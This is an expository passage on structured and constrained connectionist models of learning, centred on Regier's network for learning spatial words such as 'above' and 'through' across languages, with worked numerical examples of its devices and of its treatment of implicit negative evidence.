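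The most serious objection to structured networks is that the designer builds in what the network would otherwise have to learn. Feldman raises this objection himself, saying that a hard-wired system of this kind seems unable to develop and adapt as a living brain does. He adds that many scientists reject such models because everything in them is explicit, so building one may reveal nothing general about intelligence.

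Feldman replies that human learning also begins with a great deal of structure, although nobody knows exactly what it is, particularly for concepts. Building in structure risks making the learning trivial, but without any, researchers can study only simple problems. Networks without initial structure are convenient to study, but on this view they are too simple to be a good guide to how people learn.

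He also proposes a way for structured networks to acquire new facts. Adult brains grow new connections too slowly to explain learning, so the useful connections must already exist in weak form. Feldman and colleagues use the example of learning that spinach is salty. The network has many spare triangular units with weak links to various combinations of foods, properties and values. With luck, one of them has links to "spinach", "has taste" and "salty". When all three are active, this unit receives more activation than the other spare units. Its links to them then strengthen, and it becomes the unit for the new fact.

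Feldman reports that, for realistic numbers of neurons and connections, the chance of finding a single spare neuron with the right links is practically zero, but the chance of finding a suitable group of about 20 is high. He takes this as another reason to reject the idea of one neuron per concept.

Recruitment of this kind answers only part of the objection. It explains how a network can add a fact in a format the designer has provided, but not how the network could discover the format or find useful features for itself as Hinton's family-tree network did. Feldman and colleagues describe their own theory of learning as very primitive, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde do not explain how SHRUTI could turn a temporary pattern of firing into a permanent fact or rule.

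In 1986 Feldman called back-propagation the best known way to study learning in structured networks, despite doubts about its speed and biological plausibility. By 1987 the Rochester group's simulation software included a library for networks trained by back-propagation. These networks could run on their own or as parts of a larger network, so a designer could combine hand-built and trained parts.

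### From Rochester to Berkeley

In 1990, after Feldman had moved to Berkeley, he, Lakoff and colleagues proposed the L0 task, which required learning. A system learns from pictures paired with true sentences, then has to judge whether a new sentence is true of a new picture. The designer does not know in advance which language the system will have to learn, so its words cannot be wired in by hand as "ham" and "salty" were. Regier's spatial-word network, which has both hand-built and trained parts, came out of this project.

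The Berkeley group later extended this division of labour to verbs. In the late 1990s, David Bailey wrote a program that learned words for hand movements, such as "push" and "pull", from simulated actions labelled with verbs. The program had built-in routines for controlling a hand. For each verb, it learned which routine to use and with what settings, such as direction and force. It could then carry out the action when given the word. Srini Narayanan used similar routines to interpret metaphors in economic news, such as an economy that "stumbles".

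Neither program was a network of simple units. Bailey's learned by a statistical method, and both represented actions with diagrams of states and transitions. The group expected that a structured network could implement these diagrams.

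## Regier's constrained connectionism: what is built in and why

The L0 task ruled out wiring spatial words in by hand, and Regier's *The human semantic potential* also argues against leaving everything to training. Reboul (1997) summarises that argument in *Regier*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book.

Regier's objection to unconstrained networks resembles Massaro's. If the same network could have learned almost anything, its success with spatial words is little evidence of how people learn them. Structured networks are easier to interpret, but the designer fixes so much in advance that they lose much of their ability to learn.

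Regier proposes building a few structural devices into a PDP network and training the rest of the network by back-propagation. A structural device is a part that the designer builds by hand to compute a known quantity, such as an angle or contact between two objects. These devices limit what the rest of the network can do.

Each device also needs independent motivation, meaning evidence from outside the modelled task. A hand-built detector for "through" could make a network easy to read and would give the right answers, but the only reason to include it would be that English has the word. A device that measures angles has independent support, because the visual cortex contains cells that respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle.

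Regier looked to vision for this evidence because he hypothesises that the human perceptual system limits how much languages can differ in the way they divide space. He followed the example of research on colour, where Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had found that colour terms follow common patterns across languages, and later studies partly linked the basic colour categories to the neurophysiology of vision. Reboul describes Regier's ambition as providing similar insights about space. If the hypothesis is right, building the visual system's computations into a model gives it the structure needed for any language's spatial terms.

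Regier's constrained connectionism is not sharply distinct from Feldman's structured connectionism. Lakoff (1993), in *Grounded Concepts Without Symbols*, calls Regier's network a structured connectionist model of the kind Feldman had long proposed. Hogan, Diederich and Finn (1998), in *Selective Attention and the Acquisition of Spatial Semantics*, prefer "partially structured", a term from Feldman's group for designed systems that contain trainable local networks. They add that even this term understates how specific some of the network's parts are. The clearest difference from Shastri's food network is that Regier assigns meanings to the input measurements and output words but not to the hidden units between them.

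### Regions that move with the landmark

The idea is easiest to see in the network Regier described in 1991, five years before the book, which learned eight English terms. It worked on still scenes in which the trajector was a single point, so learning "above" meant learning which points count as above the landmark.

An ordinary network can learn a fixed region of the picture by combining several dividing lines. But the region above a small triangle near the top of the picture differs in size, shape and position from the region above a large circle in the middle, so one fixed region can't represent "above" for both landmarks.

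Regier's solution was the parameterised region, in which every dividing line has to pass through a key point of the landmark. There are five key points: the centre of mass and the four corners of the bounding box, which is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the landmark. For a trajector at (x, y) and a key point at (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>), a unit with weights w<sub>x</sub> and w<sub>y</sub> receives

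net input = (x − x<sub>i</sub>)w<sub>x</sub> + (y − y<sub>i</sub>)w<sub>y</sub>

The designer fixes the subtractions, and training sets the weights. If the trajector is exactly at the key point, both brackets are zero, so the net input is zero whatever the weights are. Training can therefore rotate the line around the key point, set which side of it turns the unit on, and make the change from off to on more or less abrupt, but it cannot move the line away from the landmark.

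Two such units are enough for a rough version of "above". Suppose one unit uses the upper left corner of the box and has weights of 1 and 1, and the other uses the upper right corner and has weights of −1 and 1. Their lines slope outwards from the top corners at 45 degrees, so the region between them widens towards the top of the picture. Coordinates run from 0 to 1, with y measured upwards. If the top corners are at (0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5) and the trajector is at (0.4, 0.6), the net inputs are:

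- left unit: (0.4 − 0.3) × 1 + (0.6 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.2
- right unit: (0.4 − 0.6) × (−1) + (0.6 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.3

Both are positive, so an output unit that requires both will label the scene "above".

Now move the landmark 0.3 to the right and leave the trajector and the weights alone. The top corners are at (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5), and the calculation becomes:

- left unit: (0.4 − 0.6) × 1 + (0.6 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.1
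- right unit: (0.4 − 0.9) × (−1) + (0.6 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.6

The left unit is now off, and the trajector no longer counts as above the landmark, which is reasonable because it is now well to the left. If the trajector also moves 0.3 to the right, the net inputs return to 0.2 and 0.3. The network does not have to relearn "above" for each position of the landmark. It does not have to relearn it for each size either, because a wider landmark has corners that are further apart, which widens the region between the lines.

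Regier's network had one hidden unit for each corner of the box and three for the centre of mass. All eight words shared these units, so a line learned for "above" could also be used for "below" or "outside".

### The inside of the landmark

Key points do not fully describe a landmark. In the example, the two lines cross at (0.45, 0.35). If the original landmark is a rectangle whose base is at a height of 0.2, the crossing is inside it, and the network will label a trajector just above the crossing as "above" the landmark. Another line along the top of the box would correct this for a rectangle but not for every shape, because a square and a circle of the same width have the same five key points. A point just inside a corner of the box is inside the square but outside the circle.

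The network therefore has a second input, a map of the landmark's interior in which pixels inside the landmark are on and the rest are off. Three more hidden units receive five pixels from this map, centred on the trajector's position. These pixels are the units' receptive field, the part of the input they can respond to. When the trajector moves, the network copies the five pixels centred on its new position to the same inputs, so the receptive field moves with it. The copying is fixed, but training sets each unit's weights on the pixels.

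Such a unit with a weight of 1 for every pixel and a threshold of 4.5 comes on only when all five pixels are inside the landmark. To detect the edge, a unit could have a weight of −4 for the central pixel, 1 for each of its four neighbours and a threshold of 0.5. Its sum is 0 far outside the landmark and 4 − 4 = 0 well inside it. If the trajector is just outside a straight edge, one neighbour is on and the centre is off, so the sum is 1 and the unit comes on. If the trajector is just inside the edge, the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so the unit stays off. This unit could help distinguish "on" from "above".

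The network had ten hidden units, seven for lines and three for the interior. Training could combine these units, for example by requiring a trajector to be between the two sloping lines and outside the landmark.

### Orientation combination

A trajector with a shape of its own does not have a single position to compare with a line, so Regier next measured the relation between the two objects directly. A second 1991 network, which learned both English and Mixtec terms, used the orientation of an imaginary line from the landmark to the trajector, drawn where they are closest. In the book, Regier calls this the proximal orientation. The closer it is to straight up, the better the scene illustrates "above".

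Regier himself pointed out a flaw in this measure. Suppose a small circle slides down the side of a triangle. The shortest line between them stays perpendicular to the side, so the proximal orientation does not change. But at some point people would stop calling the circle "above" the triangle. Regier suggested that the orientation of the line between the two centres of mass must also matter.

For a triangle whose sides slope at 45 degrees, the proximal orientation is 45 degrees from vertical all the way down. The centre-of-mass orientation, measured along the line between the centres, is about 15 degrees from vertical when a very small circle is near the top and about 100 degrees when it is near the bottom. The average of the two measures rises from 30 to about 72 degrees, which fits the intuition that the circle gradually stops being above the triangle. The 1991 network left out the centre-of-mass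 orientation to keep the explanation simple, but the 1996 model included it.

The network also needs to compare a measured orientation with a reference such as the vertical. Regier used hidden units that respond most strongly to one orientation and less strongly to others. If θ is the unit's preferred orientation, φ is the measured one and σ is the unit's tolerance, its activation is

exp(−[(sin θ − sin φ)² + (cos θ − cos φ)²] / σ²)

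Writing each angle as a sine and a cosine gives similar values to similar directions, including 359 degrees and 1 degree, which are far apart as numbers. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to straight up and has a tolerance of 0.5. Its activation is 1 for a trajector directly overhead, about 0.62 for one 20 degrees off, and about 0.10 for one 45 degrees off. A larger tolerance would give a looser meaning of "above".

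The form of this function is built in, but the tolerance is learned, as is the preferred orientation in some units. The 1991 network began with no information that the vertical was important. Three of its seven orientation units learned their preferred orientations, which were generally the vertical, left and right.

The other four took their references from the landmark, two from its long axis and two from its short one. English speakers need such references for "in front of", which depends on which way a person is facing, and Mixtec speakers need them for "belly". If an upright landmark has a marked front, both short-axis units are tuned to that direction, so a trajector in front of the landmark activates both. If a horizontal landmark has no marked direction, one unit is tuned to up and the other to down, and a trajector below the landmark activates only the second. The trained network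 classified this case as "belly" because the active unit's direction coincided with downward vertical. Either of the two units could have been the active one, because Regier forced their links to any given unit in the next layer to have the same weight.

The 1996 model's first structural device is orientation combination. According to Reboul, it computes a weighted combination of three orientations: the proximal orientation, the centre-of-mass orientation and the direction in which forces would tend to move the trajector. It then measures how well the orientations align with references such as the upright vertical.

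The main evidence cited for this device is orientation-sensitive cells in the brain. *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter by George Lakoff and Mark Johnson (1999), counts the use of such cells for words like "above" among Regier's major insights. The cells support the network's use of units tuned to different angles, since brains also represent orientation this way. They give less support to applying those units to imaginary lines between two objects, as Regier's model does, because the cells respond to lines that are visible in the image.

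Regier later revised this part of the theory. *Grounding Spatial Language in Perception* (Regier and Carlson, 2001) bases "above" on attention and on a sum of vectors that represents the overall direction from one object to the other. The later model still bases the word on direction but computes that direction differently, so the two orientations in the 1996 model were not the only way to build direction in.

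### Map comparison

The second device, map comparison, detects contact and inclusion. It can distinguish a circle that rests on a square from one that hovers just above it, which orientation cannot do. It uses three maps of the same picture: the outline of the trajector, the outline of the landmark and the interior of the landmark. If the two outlines meet, the objects are in contact. If the trajector's outline overlaps the landmark's interior, the trajector is at least partly inside. Lakoff describes the network's version of "in" as overlap with an interior and its version of "out" as the absence of overlap.

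Three findings about vision support this device. The first is that the visual system contains topographic maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. This arrangement lets a network compare two such maps point by point.

Contact draws on centre-surround receptive fields. A cell with such a field responds in opposite ways to light at the centre of a small area and light around that centre, which makes the cell sensitive to edges. The edge-detecting unit described above has the same arrangement, with a weight of −4 at the centre and 1 for each neighbour.

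Inclusion draws on "filling-in", which V. S. Ramachandran and Richard Gregory studied in 1991. People who stare at a textured display with a small blank patch soon see the texture spread over the patch. A mechanism that spreads activity across a map until it reaches an outline could also identify an object's interior. Lakoff and Johnson say this should play a central role in the notion of containment.

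This makes it plausible that a brain could compute contact and inclusion, but it does not show that people use these mechanisms to understand "on" and "in". Lakoff wrote the foreword to Regier's book and strongly supports the model, but even *The Embodied Mind* presents it as an existence proof that structures of a kind found in the visual system can learn spatial concepts. Hogan and colleagues note that Regier carefully avoided controversy over whether the model's parts correspond to particular structures in the brain. They see the model as an abstract version of the visual pathway that processes where objects are.

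The 1991 network was even further from biology. Regier used an ordinary program to calculate the orientations and the interior map, and hoped that a fixed connectionist stage would eventually replace it. The biological evidence therefore supported his choice of what to measure, but the network did not measure it the way a brain would.

### Source, path and destination

Words such as "through" and "out of" describe events, so the 1996 model also had to process films. Its third device, source-path-destination, divides each film into the first frame (the source), the last frame (the destination), and everything in between (the path).

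The device stores the source and the destination separately but condenses the path. Tabor explains that it does this with units that record the maximum, minimum and average values of other units. The maximum indicates whether something happened at any point, such as the trajector being inside the landmark. The minimum indicates whether a relation lasted throughout, since a single frame without it lowers the value. The average roughly indicates how much of the time the relation lasted.

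This gives the trained layers the fixed number of inputs they need, even though the films vary in length. A path of three frames and a path of 30 produce the same number of values. However, the device discards the times of events along the path. If a circle touches the top of a rectangle and then its side, the path values are the same as if it had touched the side first. Regier used this limitation to predict which words languages can have.

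Most connectionist researchers had tried to handle time with more general methods. In Elman's networks, for example, the hidden layer receives a copy of its own previous state, and the network learns what to store through training. Tabor contrasts such methods with Regier's task-specific detectors. An analyst already knows what kind of information a detector stores about the path. A unit that records a maximum holds the highest value another unit has reached, although the analyst still has to find out what that other unit means.

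The evidence for the third device is weaker. Reboul reports that research on perception at least partly motivates all three, but does not say which findings support this one. Lakoff and Johnson describe support from linguistics. They argue that people understand motion using a schema with a source, a path and a goal, and that words such as "through", "along" and "toward" depend on it. Linguists identified such schemas by studying spatial words, which the model also has to learn, so this evidence is less independent than the evidence from orientation-sensitive cells, which researchers discovered without considering language.

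### From pixels to "through"

A five-frame film shows how the devices work together. In it, a small circle enters a rectangle from the left, crosses it and leaves on the right. The numbers below are illustrative, but the order of the steps follows the published descriptions of the model.

**Labelling the objects (fixed).** The input labels the rectangle as the landmark and the circle as the trajector, and the system separates them into two grids of pixels before the network receives them. Hogan and colleagues point out that this labelling is important because a picture of a circle over a square is an example of "above" if the circle is the trajector, but of "below" if the square is. The model cannot find objects in a scene, and Regier did not intend it to.

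**Measuring each frame (mostly fixed).** Suppose the circle's outline consists of eight pixels. Map comparison counts how many of these pixels are inside the rectangle. The counts for the five frames are 0, 4, 8, 4 and 0, or 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 as proportions. It also detects contact in the second and fourth frames, where the outlines cross. Orientation combination finds that the circle is to the left of the rectangle in the first frame and to the right in the last. The designer chose these measurements, but training can adjust some of the devices' settings, such as the tolerance for an angle, to suit the language.

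**Recognising "in" (learned).** The measurements for each frame go to trained units that have no preassigned meaning. But if "in" is among the words the network is learning, training is likely to produce a unit that responds when the trajector is inside the landmark. Suppose this unit's activation equals the proportion of the outline inside the rectangle.

The fixed source-path-destination structure stores the film by keeping the unit's values for the first and last frames, both 0, and the maximum (1), minimum (0.5) and average (0.67) of its values for the three frames in between. The maximum is essential because the circle is outside the rectangle when the film ends, and the final frame doesn't show that it was ever inside. Tabor notes that Regier's account of "through" depends on this step, because the maximum can record that the circle was inside only if a unit recognised "in" at the time.

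**Choosing the word (learned).** The stored values go to further trained connections, which activate the output units for words. Three of the values already separate "through" from several similar events:

| Film | First frame | Maximum on the path | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle passes through the rectangle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circle moves in and stays there | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle starts inside and moves out | 1 | 1 | 0 |
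| Circle passes over the rectangle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single unit could make this distinction with weights of −1, 1 and −1 for the three columns and a threshold of 0.5. Its sum is 1 for the first film and 0 for the others, so it comes on only for "through". Back-propagation has to find weights that work this way from films labelled with single words, where each label also serves as weak evidence against the other words.

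The network produces an answer after every frame because nothing in the input indicates how long the film will be. The answer after the last frame counts as the answer to the whole film. After the third frame of the example, the circle is inside the rectangle, and the "through" unit has a sum of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the film stopped there, "in" would be the right word. After the fourth frame, the sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold. The unit comes on only after the fifth frame, when the circle is completely outside again.

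This unit would still give the wrong answer for one kind of film. If the circle enters from the left, turns round and leaves on the left, the three values are again 0, 1 and 0, but English speakers would not usually say that it went through the rectangle. The network also has to use the orientations in the first and last frames. A circle moving horizontally goes through only if it starts on the left and finishes on the right, or the reverse. This condition has the same form as exclusive-or, so no single unit can compute it from the two orientations, and the network needs hidden units whose roles depend on training. They will learn the distinction only if the circle turns back in some of the training films, because otherwise a network that ignores the orientations will make no errors on them.

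## How Regier's network learns spatial words, and what it achieved

Each film in Regier's training set is labelled with one word that describes it, and the network is never told which words don't. Regier imposed this restriction because children seem to learn under similar conditions. Child language researchers have often observed that adults tell children what things are called but rarely what they are not called. They have mostly discussed the problem this creates for learning grammar, but it also affects spatial words, because a learner who hears only correct uses of "above" still has to work out where the word stops applying.

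### Finding the edge of a word

Regier gives the example of a landmark with four points over it, all labelled "above". Many regions contain these points. One is a small patch around them, another also includes the space on every side of the landmark, and a third adds the landmark's interior. The correct region has no upper limit, but the four points give no reason to prefer it.

A cautious learner could choose the smallest region that contains all the examples. This region would always be bounded, so it would be wrong for "above" and "outside", whose regions extend indefinitely.

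Back-propagation has the opposite problem. If every example of "outside" has a target of 1, the error signal for that output unit is never negative, so it never pushes the unit's activation down. The network can remove all the error by keeping the unit on for every scene.

Children do receive some corrections. In *Negative Evidence Drives Lexical Development*, Schaffert, Gasser and Smith (1997) point out that a child who calls a plate "moon" may hear that it is a plate, not a moon, but only after making the mistake. They taught children new names in weekly sessions, correcting one group and giving the other no feedback, and the two groups' errors developed differently. They also built a network that learned from corrections to its own answers. At first it rarely answered, so it received only positive evidence and came to apply words too widely. It was then corrected for these errors, and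 they declined.

In *20-month-olds can use negative evidence while learning word meanings*, De Carvalho and Dautriche (2025) found that children can use negative evidence before the age of two. Regier's network may therefore have less information than a child does. If it succeeds, it shows that spatial words can be learned without corrections, but children may still learn them partly from corrections.

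### One relation, one name

Regier's solution is to treat each correct example of one word as an implicit negative example of all the others. A scene labelled "above" is a counterexample to "below", "inside" and the other five words in the network's vocabulary. These negatives are implicit because nobody has said that the other words are wrong.

The idea comes from research on the names of objects. In 1987, the psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children assume each object has only one name, an assumption called mutual exclusivity. This learning strategy has many exceptions. For example, an office chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture. Regier applies the same assumption to spatial relations.

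Regier finds related evidence in a 1979 study by Judith Johnston and Dan Slobin of children learning English, Italian, Serbo-Croatian and Turkish. The children learned words for locations faster when those words had few synonyms. Regier notes that a preference for one word per meaning differs slightly from mutual exclusivity. "Chair" and "throne" can apply to the same object, which mutual exclusivity rules out, but they have different meanings, so a child who prefers one word per meaning could still accept both.

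Under this scheme, what the network learns about a word depends on the other words in its vocabulary. If "above" were the only word, it would have no implicit negatives. Regier connects this with structuralism, a tradition in linguistics which holds that a word's meaning comes partly from its contrasts with other words.

Mutual exclusivity produces false negatives because spatial words overlap. Everything above a box is also outside it, but a scene labelled "above" counts as evidence against "outside". "Outside" is the worst affected of the eight words, because only "inside" supplies real counterexamples to it. "Above", "below", "on", "off", "to the left of" and "to the right of" all supply false ones. When Regier plotted the training data for "outside" around tall rectangles, false negatives appeared among the positive examples, and some positions had both positive and negative labels.

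### Weakening the implicit negatives

Regier keeps the implicit negatives but gives them less weight, because they come from a fallible assumption and the positive examples are always correct. Back-propagation normally reduces the squared error

E = ½ Σ (t − o)²

where t is the target activation of an output unit, o is its actual activation, and the sum covers all the output units and training scenes. Regier divides each difference by a number β before squaring it:

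E = ½ Σ ((t − o) / β)²

For a positive example, β is 1, which changes nothing. For an implicit negative, β is an attenuation factor, which Regier set to 32.

The error for an implicit negative is divided by 32 before it is squared, so it counts 1/32², or 1/1,024, as much as an equal error for a positive example. Suppose the "outside" unit has an activation of 0.5 for two scenes, one labelled "outside" and the other "above". The first adds ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 to the total error, and the second adds ½ × (0.5/32)², or about 0.00012. The error signals that change the weights differ by the same ratio. Regier also says the error signals are attenuated by a factor of 32, which would make the ratio 32 to 1, but the formula gives 1,024 to 1.

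A simple calculation shows how such weak evidence can still have an effect. Suppose the training data include the same position outside a landmark seven times, once with the label "outside" and six times with labels such as "above" or "off". If each implicit negative has a weight of w relative to a positive example, the error for the "outside" unit at this position is

½[(1 − o)² + 6wo²]

which is lowest when o = 1/(1 + 6w). A position inside the landmark has only implicit negatives for "outside", so its error is lowest when o = 0, however small w is, provided that it is more than zero. The best outputs are therefore:

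| Weight of an implicit negative | Position outside the landmark | Position inside the landmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignored) | 1 | any value |
| 1 (full strength) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1/1,024 (weakened) | 0.99 | 0 |

Where positive and weakened negative examples both occur, the positives easily outweigh the negatives. Inside the landmark there are no positive examples of "outside", so even weak negative evidence is enough to turn the unit off. With a ratio of 32 to 1, the best output for the outside position would be 0.84, so the method would work on either reading.

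The calculation treats each position separately, but in a network the same weights affect many positions. Positive examples near the edge of a landmark can therefore raise the output inside it, so the negatives must be strong enough to prevent this. Tabor reports that in Regier's book only an intermediate strength produced the correct meaning of "outside". When the negatives had no effect, the network applied the word everywhere, and when they were too strong, it recognised only some of the positions outside the landmark.

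Tabor criticises Regier for stipulating the relative strength of the two kinds of evidence instead of deriving it. The best value could depend on the vocabulary, since a language whose spatial words overlap more will produce more false negatives. Tabor suggests it may be possible to derive the value from general principles about how relations such as inclusion and contact extend to new cases.

People may not give implicit negatives a constant weight either, so a single fixed factor may be a simplification. In *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths found that people's use of such evidence when learning rules about verbs can depend on how the learning problem is presented, though their work concerns grammar rather than spatial words.

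### Trained on rectangles, tested on a triangle

Regier tested the method in 1991 on the eight-word network, whose dividing lines pass through key points of the landmark. Every landmark in the training scenes was a rectangle.

For the test, Regier used a triangle in a position where the network had not seen a landmark before. He recorded the activation of the "outside" unit with the trajector at each point of a grid, and drew a circle at each point whose size represented the activation. He did this for three ways of training the network:

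- With no negatives, the network applied "outside" everywhere, even to the interior of the triangle.
- With implicit negatives at full strength, it learned the word very poorly. The details of the map varied between runs, but the quality was always about the same.
- With weakened implicit negatives, it learned the word much better, and distinguished the interior of the triangle from the area around it.

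Regier reports that the network learned all eight words. The paper shows a map only for "outside", but he reports that the other seven generalised to new landmarks in a similar way. The paper gives no error rates, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

The hand-built parts of the network were the same in all three cases, so the maps differ because negative evidence was treated differently. Lakoff attributes the success of Regier's later model to its use of structures from the visual system and doubts that any model could succeed without them. Even if Lakoff is right that such structures are necessary, the experiment shows that hand-built parts are not sufficient, since the network had the same parts in all three cases and succeeded in only one.

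The parts help explain how the network could generalise from rectangles to a triangle. A rectangle fills its bounding box, so in the training scenes "outside the box" and "outside the landmark" were the same region. A network with only the key points could have learned four lines along the sides of the box. It would then have treated the empty corners of the triangle's box as part of the triangle. The map of the landmark's interior offers a simpler solution that works for both shapes.

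The interior map also makes it easier to use weak negatives, because it gives the network different inputs for a point well inside the landmark and a point outside it. If the inputs were the same, the network would have to give both points the same output. The positive examples of "outside" would then outweigh the weakened negatives, and the network would wrongly apply the word to points inside the landmark.

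These contributions follow from the design, but the experiment did not measure them. Doing so would have required training another network, without the interior map or the key points, on the same scenes with the same weakened negatives.

### Stronger evidence from opposites

The 1991 network uses a single attenuation factor, which weakens the true negatives as well as the false ones. A scene labelled "inside" is excellent evidence against "outside", but it counts no more against "outside" than a scene labelled "above" does.

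Reboul reports that Regier's 1996 book refines the method by treating implicit negatives from antonyms as strong evidence and those from other words as weak evidence. For "outside", this gives the genuine counterexamples from "inside" more weight without strengthening the six sources of false negatives. The factor chosen for the remaining words should then matter less, because the weak negatives are no longer the only evidence that keeps "outside" from spreading into the landmark.

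The drawback is that the designer has to specify which words are antonyms. Reboul describes this as prior knowledge, in keeping with the general approach of constrained connectionism. But it concerns the vocabulary of a particular language, whereas the angle and contact detectors represent abilities that speakers of every language share. Antonyms are also harder to specify in some languages than in English. In Mixtec, for example, the opposite of the word for "belly" is the word for a human's back when the object is upright, and the word for an animal's back when it is horizontal.

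In his review of the book, French (1999) says it goes a long way towards solving the problem of missing negative examples. This is a fair assessment of what the network can do, but the refined solution does not explain how a child would discover which words are opposites.

### Words from five languages

The second 1991 network learned six terms from Chalcatongo Mixtec and ten from English, including "in front of" and "in back of". Regier lists the Mixtec terms as the words for gut, head, belly, foot, animal's back and human's back.

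The training scenes for "belly" included upright landmarks that faced left or right, and horizontal ones with and without a marked direction. The network learned both uses of the word with a single output unit.

According to Reboul, the 1996 model learned words from English, German, Russian, Japanese and Mixtec. The English words were "above", "below", "left", "right", "in", "on", "over", "around", "through" and "out of". French mentions a single Russian preposition that means "out from under". The model's source-path-destination device suits such a word because it stores the trajector's starting position, below the landmark in the first frame, separately from its position in the last frame.

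Even closely related languages can disagree about static scenes. Gasser and Colunga (1997), in *Playpen*, compare the words that four languages use for contact and containment:

| Language | Words and the relations they cover |
|---|---|
| Spanish | *en* for contact and containment |
| English | "on" for contact, "in" for containment |
| German | *auf* for contact with a surface below, *an* for contact with a vertical surface |
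| Korean | *sok* for containment with a tight fit, *ahn* for containment with a loose fit |

Regier's devices provide the information needed for the German distinction. Map comparison detects contact in both cases, and orientation combination detects whether the trajector is above the landmark or beside it. Training can connect both measurements to one word or use them to distinguish two words, so the designer does not have to decide in advance whether the language has one word for contact or two.

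Children also seem to learn the categories of their own language directly. Gasser and Colunga cite research by Soonja Choi and Melissa Bowerman, who found that Korean children learn the distinction between tight and loose fit early. The children do not start with a general category of containment and divide it later. This fits Regier's decision to build in measurements instead of a universal set of spatial categories, although Korean was not one of the model's five languages.

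The model's success with five languages shows that the same devices can support several ways of dividing space. The sample is small, however, and three of the languages (English, German and Russian) belong to the same family. The model learned only some of the spatial terms in each language, and Regier acknowledges that it could not learn the system of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language that uses compass directions.

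### Graded answers from all-or-nothing labels

People regard some scenes as better examples of a word than others. The network can make similar distinctions, because Regier interprets the activation of an output unit as a measure of how well its word fits the scene.

Reboul reports that the 1996 model shows some of these effects, known as prototype effects. The training labels contain no gradations, because each film is labelled only with a word. The built-in orientation units probably account for much of the effect. Their activation is graded, so even an output unit trained on targets of 0 and 1 will tend to produce intermediate values for intermediate angles.

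Such prototype effects would therefore be stronger evidence for the model if they had emerged without a graded mechanism. Comparing the network's gradations with those of human speakers is a more demanding test. Regier and Carlson later studied this question for words such as "above", combining experiments with a different model of how people judge direction.

Judgements about events are harder to grade. A film of a circle passing through the very edge of a rectangle might be a poor example of "through", but the model summarises the path without identifying which moments matter most. Regier suggested that the model could give graded answers by selecting a few key frames from each film, but according to Reboul this was only a proposal.

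### Several senses and the speaker's point of view

Many spatial words have more than one sense. "Over", for example, can describe the position of a lamp hanging above a table or the path of a ball flying across a wall. Reboul explains that Regier distinguishes two cases. In the first, a single abstract sense covers all the uses of a word, and the network can produce the necessary variations if it learns words with related meanings at the same time. In the second, the uses share no such sense, and the best approach seems to be to train the network on the whole set of contrasting words together, so that implicit negatives can mark out each use.

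The hidden layer lets one output unit respond to two unrelated kinds of scene, just as it lets one unit represent exclusive-or by responding to two separate combinations of inputs. But the network does not separately represent that these are two senses of one word. Reboul notes that learning the contrasting words together does not show that the network groups a word's senses in any way.

Other words depend on the speaker's point of view, which linguists call deixis. English speakers usually say a ball is "in front of" a tree if it is between them and the tree. Someone on the opposite side would say the same ball is behind the tree. The positions of the ball and the tree don't determine which description is right, so a network given only those positions could not learn to choose between them, however much training it received.

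Regier extended the model to handle deixis by adding a simple indication to the films. Reboul considers this enough to show that the model can handle deictic words. The change was small because the information was missing from the input, and the trained layers could learn to use it once it was added.

Regier also proposed extensions that would need new measurements. The length of the lines between the two objects could help the model learn "near" and "far". The model had been trained only on convex objects, which have no hollows, so its success with "in" does not extend to a ball in a cup seen from the side. For objects with hollows, he suggested using the convex hull, the shape that a tight elastic band would form around an object, which could also help with "between".

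### Language without other spatial knowledge

The model only works from scenes to words. Gasser and Colunga point out that it does not explain how a child learns to understand a spatial word, which would require going from the word to a matching scene. In their own network, activation can pass in both directions between vision and language, and the same units represent word meanings and non-linguistic concepts.

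They also object that Regier's model has no obvious place for concepts that do not depend on language. It learns spatial categories only to choose words, but children look at objects, handle them and put them into containers before they can speak. Reboul reports that Regier regards the absence of these concepts as the model's main weakness. Adding them would be difficult because the model would need to include desires, actions and reactions, and it can only take films as input.

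This affects how far the learning results apply to children. The network has to discover containment from labelled films while also learning to separate "in" from the other words. A child who already understands containment only has to learn which word goes with it, and may need much less help from implicit negatives.

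## Deep networks assembled from task-specific modules

Regier's model covers little beyond the geometry of spatial words. In *Modular Mechanistic Networks*, Dobnik and Kelleher (2018) suggest using models like it as parts of larger networks. They argue that deep learning already resembles constrained connectionism because its designers choose different architectures for different tasks. They think designers should base these choices on theories of the task more often.

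### Theory-driven and data-driven models

Dobnik and Kelleher call a model "mechanistic" if it implements a theory of its domain, and "phenomenological" if it mainly fits the observed relationship between inputs and outputs. For example, a probability model laid out to mirror a theory of what causes what is mechanistic, while a general-purpose formula chosen because it scored best among several is phenomenological. In language processing, mechanistic models give detailed analyses but fail outside a narrow domain, whereas phenomenological models handle varied language but analyse it less deeply.

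Dobnik and Kelleher accept Massaro's objection that an unconstrained network can learn almost anything, and they cite Feldman and Regier as early examples of researchers who built in constraints. They also argue that deep learning owes its success partly to architectures that suit their tasks, in addition to the large datasets, powerful computers and adaptable networks that people usually credit.

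They describe several degrees of guidance. With no guidance, the designer connects every unit in each layer to every unit in the next and leaves the rest to training. Weak guidance makes some structures easier to learn. For example, the memory in a recurrent network such as Elman's helps it process sentences. With strong guidance, the designer specifies the structure and training only sets its parameters. Regier's network combines strong guidance in its structural devices with much less in the layers they feed.

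Domain knowledge can influence a network's architecture, as it did in machine translation. One module processes the original sentence and another generates the translation. Languages order their words differently, so designers let the second module draw on any part of the original as it generates each word. This mechanism, called attention, gives each part of the original a weight that determines how much it contributes at that step.

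Dobnik and Kelleher propose modelling spatial language by training a separate module for each kind of knowledge that spatial words depend on, such as geometry, viewpoint and the functions of objects. The designer would then freeze the modules' weights and use back-propagation to train further layers that join the modules. The designer would need a theory of each module's task but, unlike in Regier's method, not a formula for performing it. Dobnik and Kelleher acknowledge, however, that no overarching theory explains how the different kinds of knowledge combine. They did not build the network they propose, so their case depends on earlier models.

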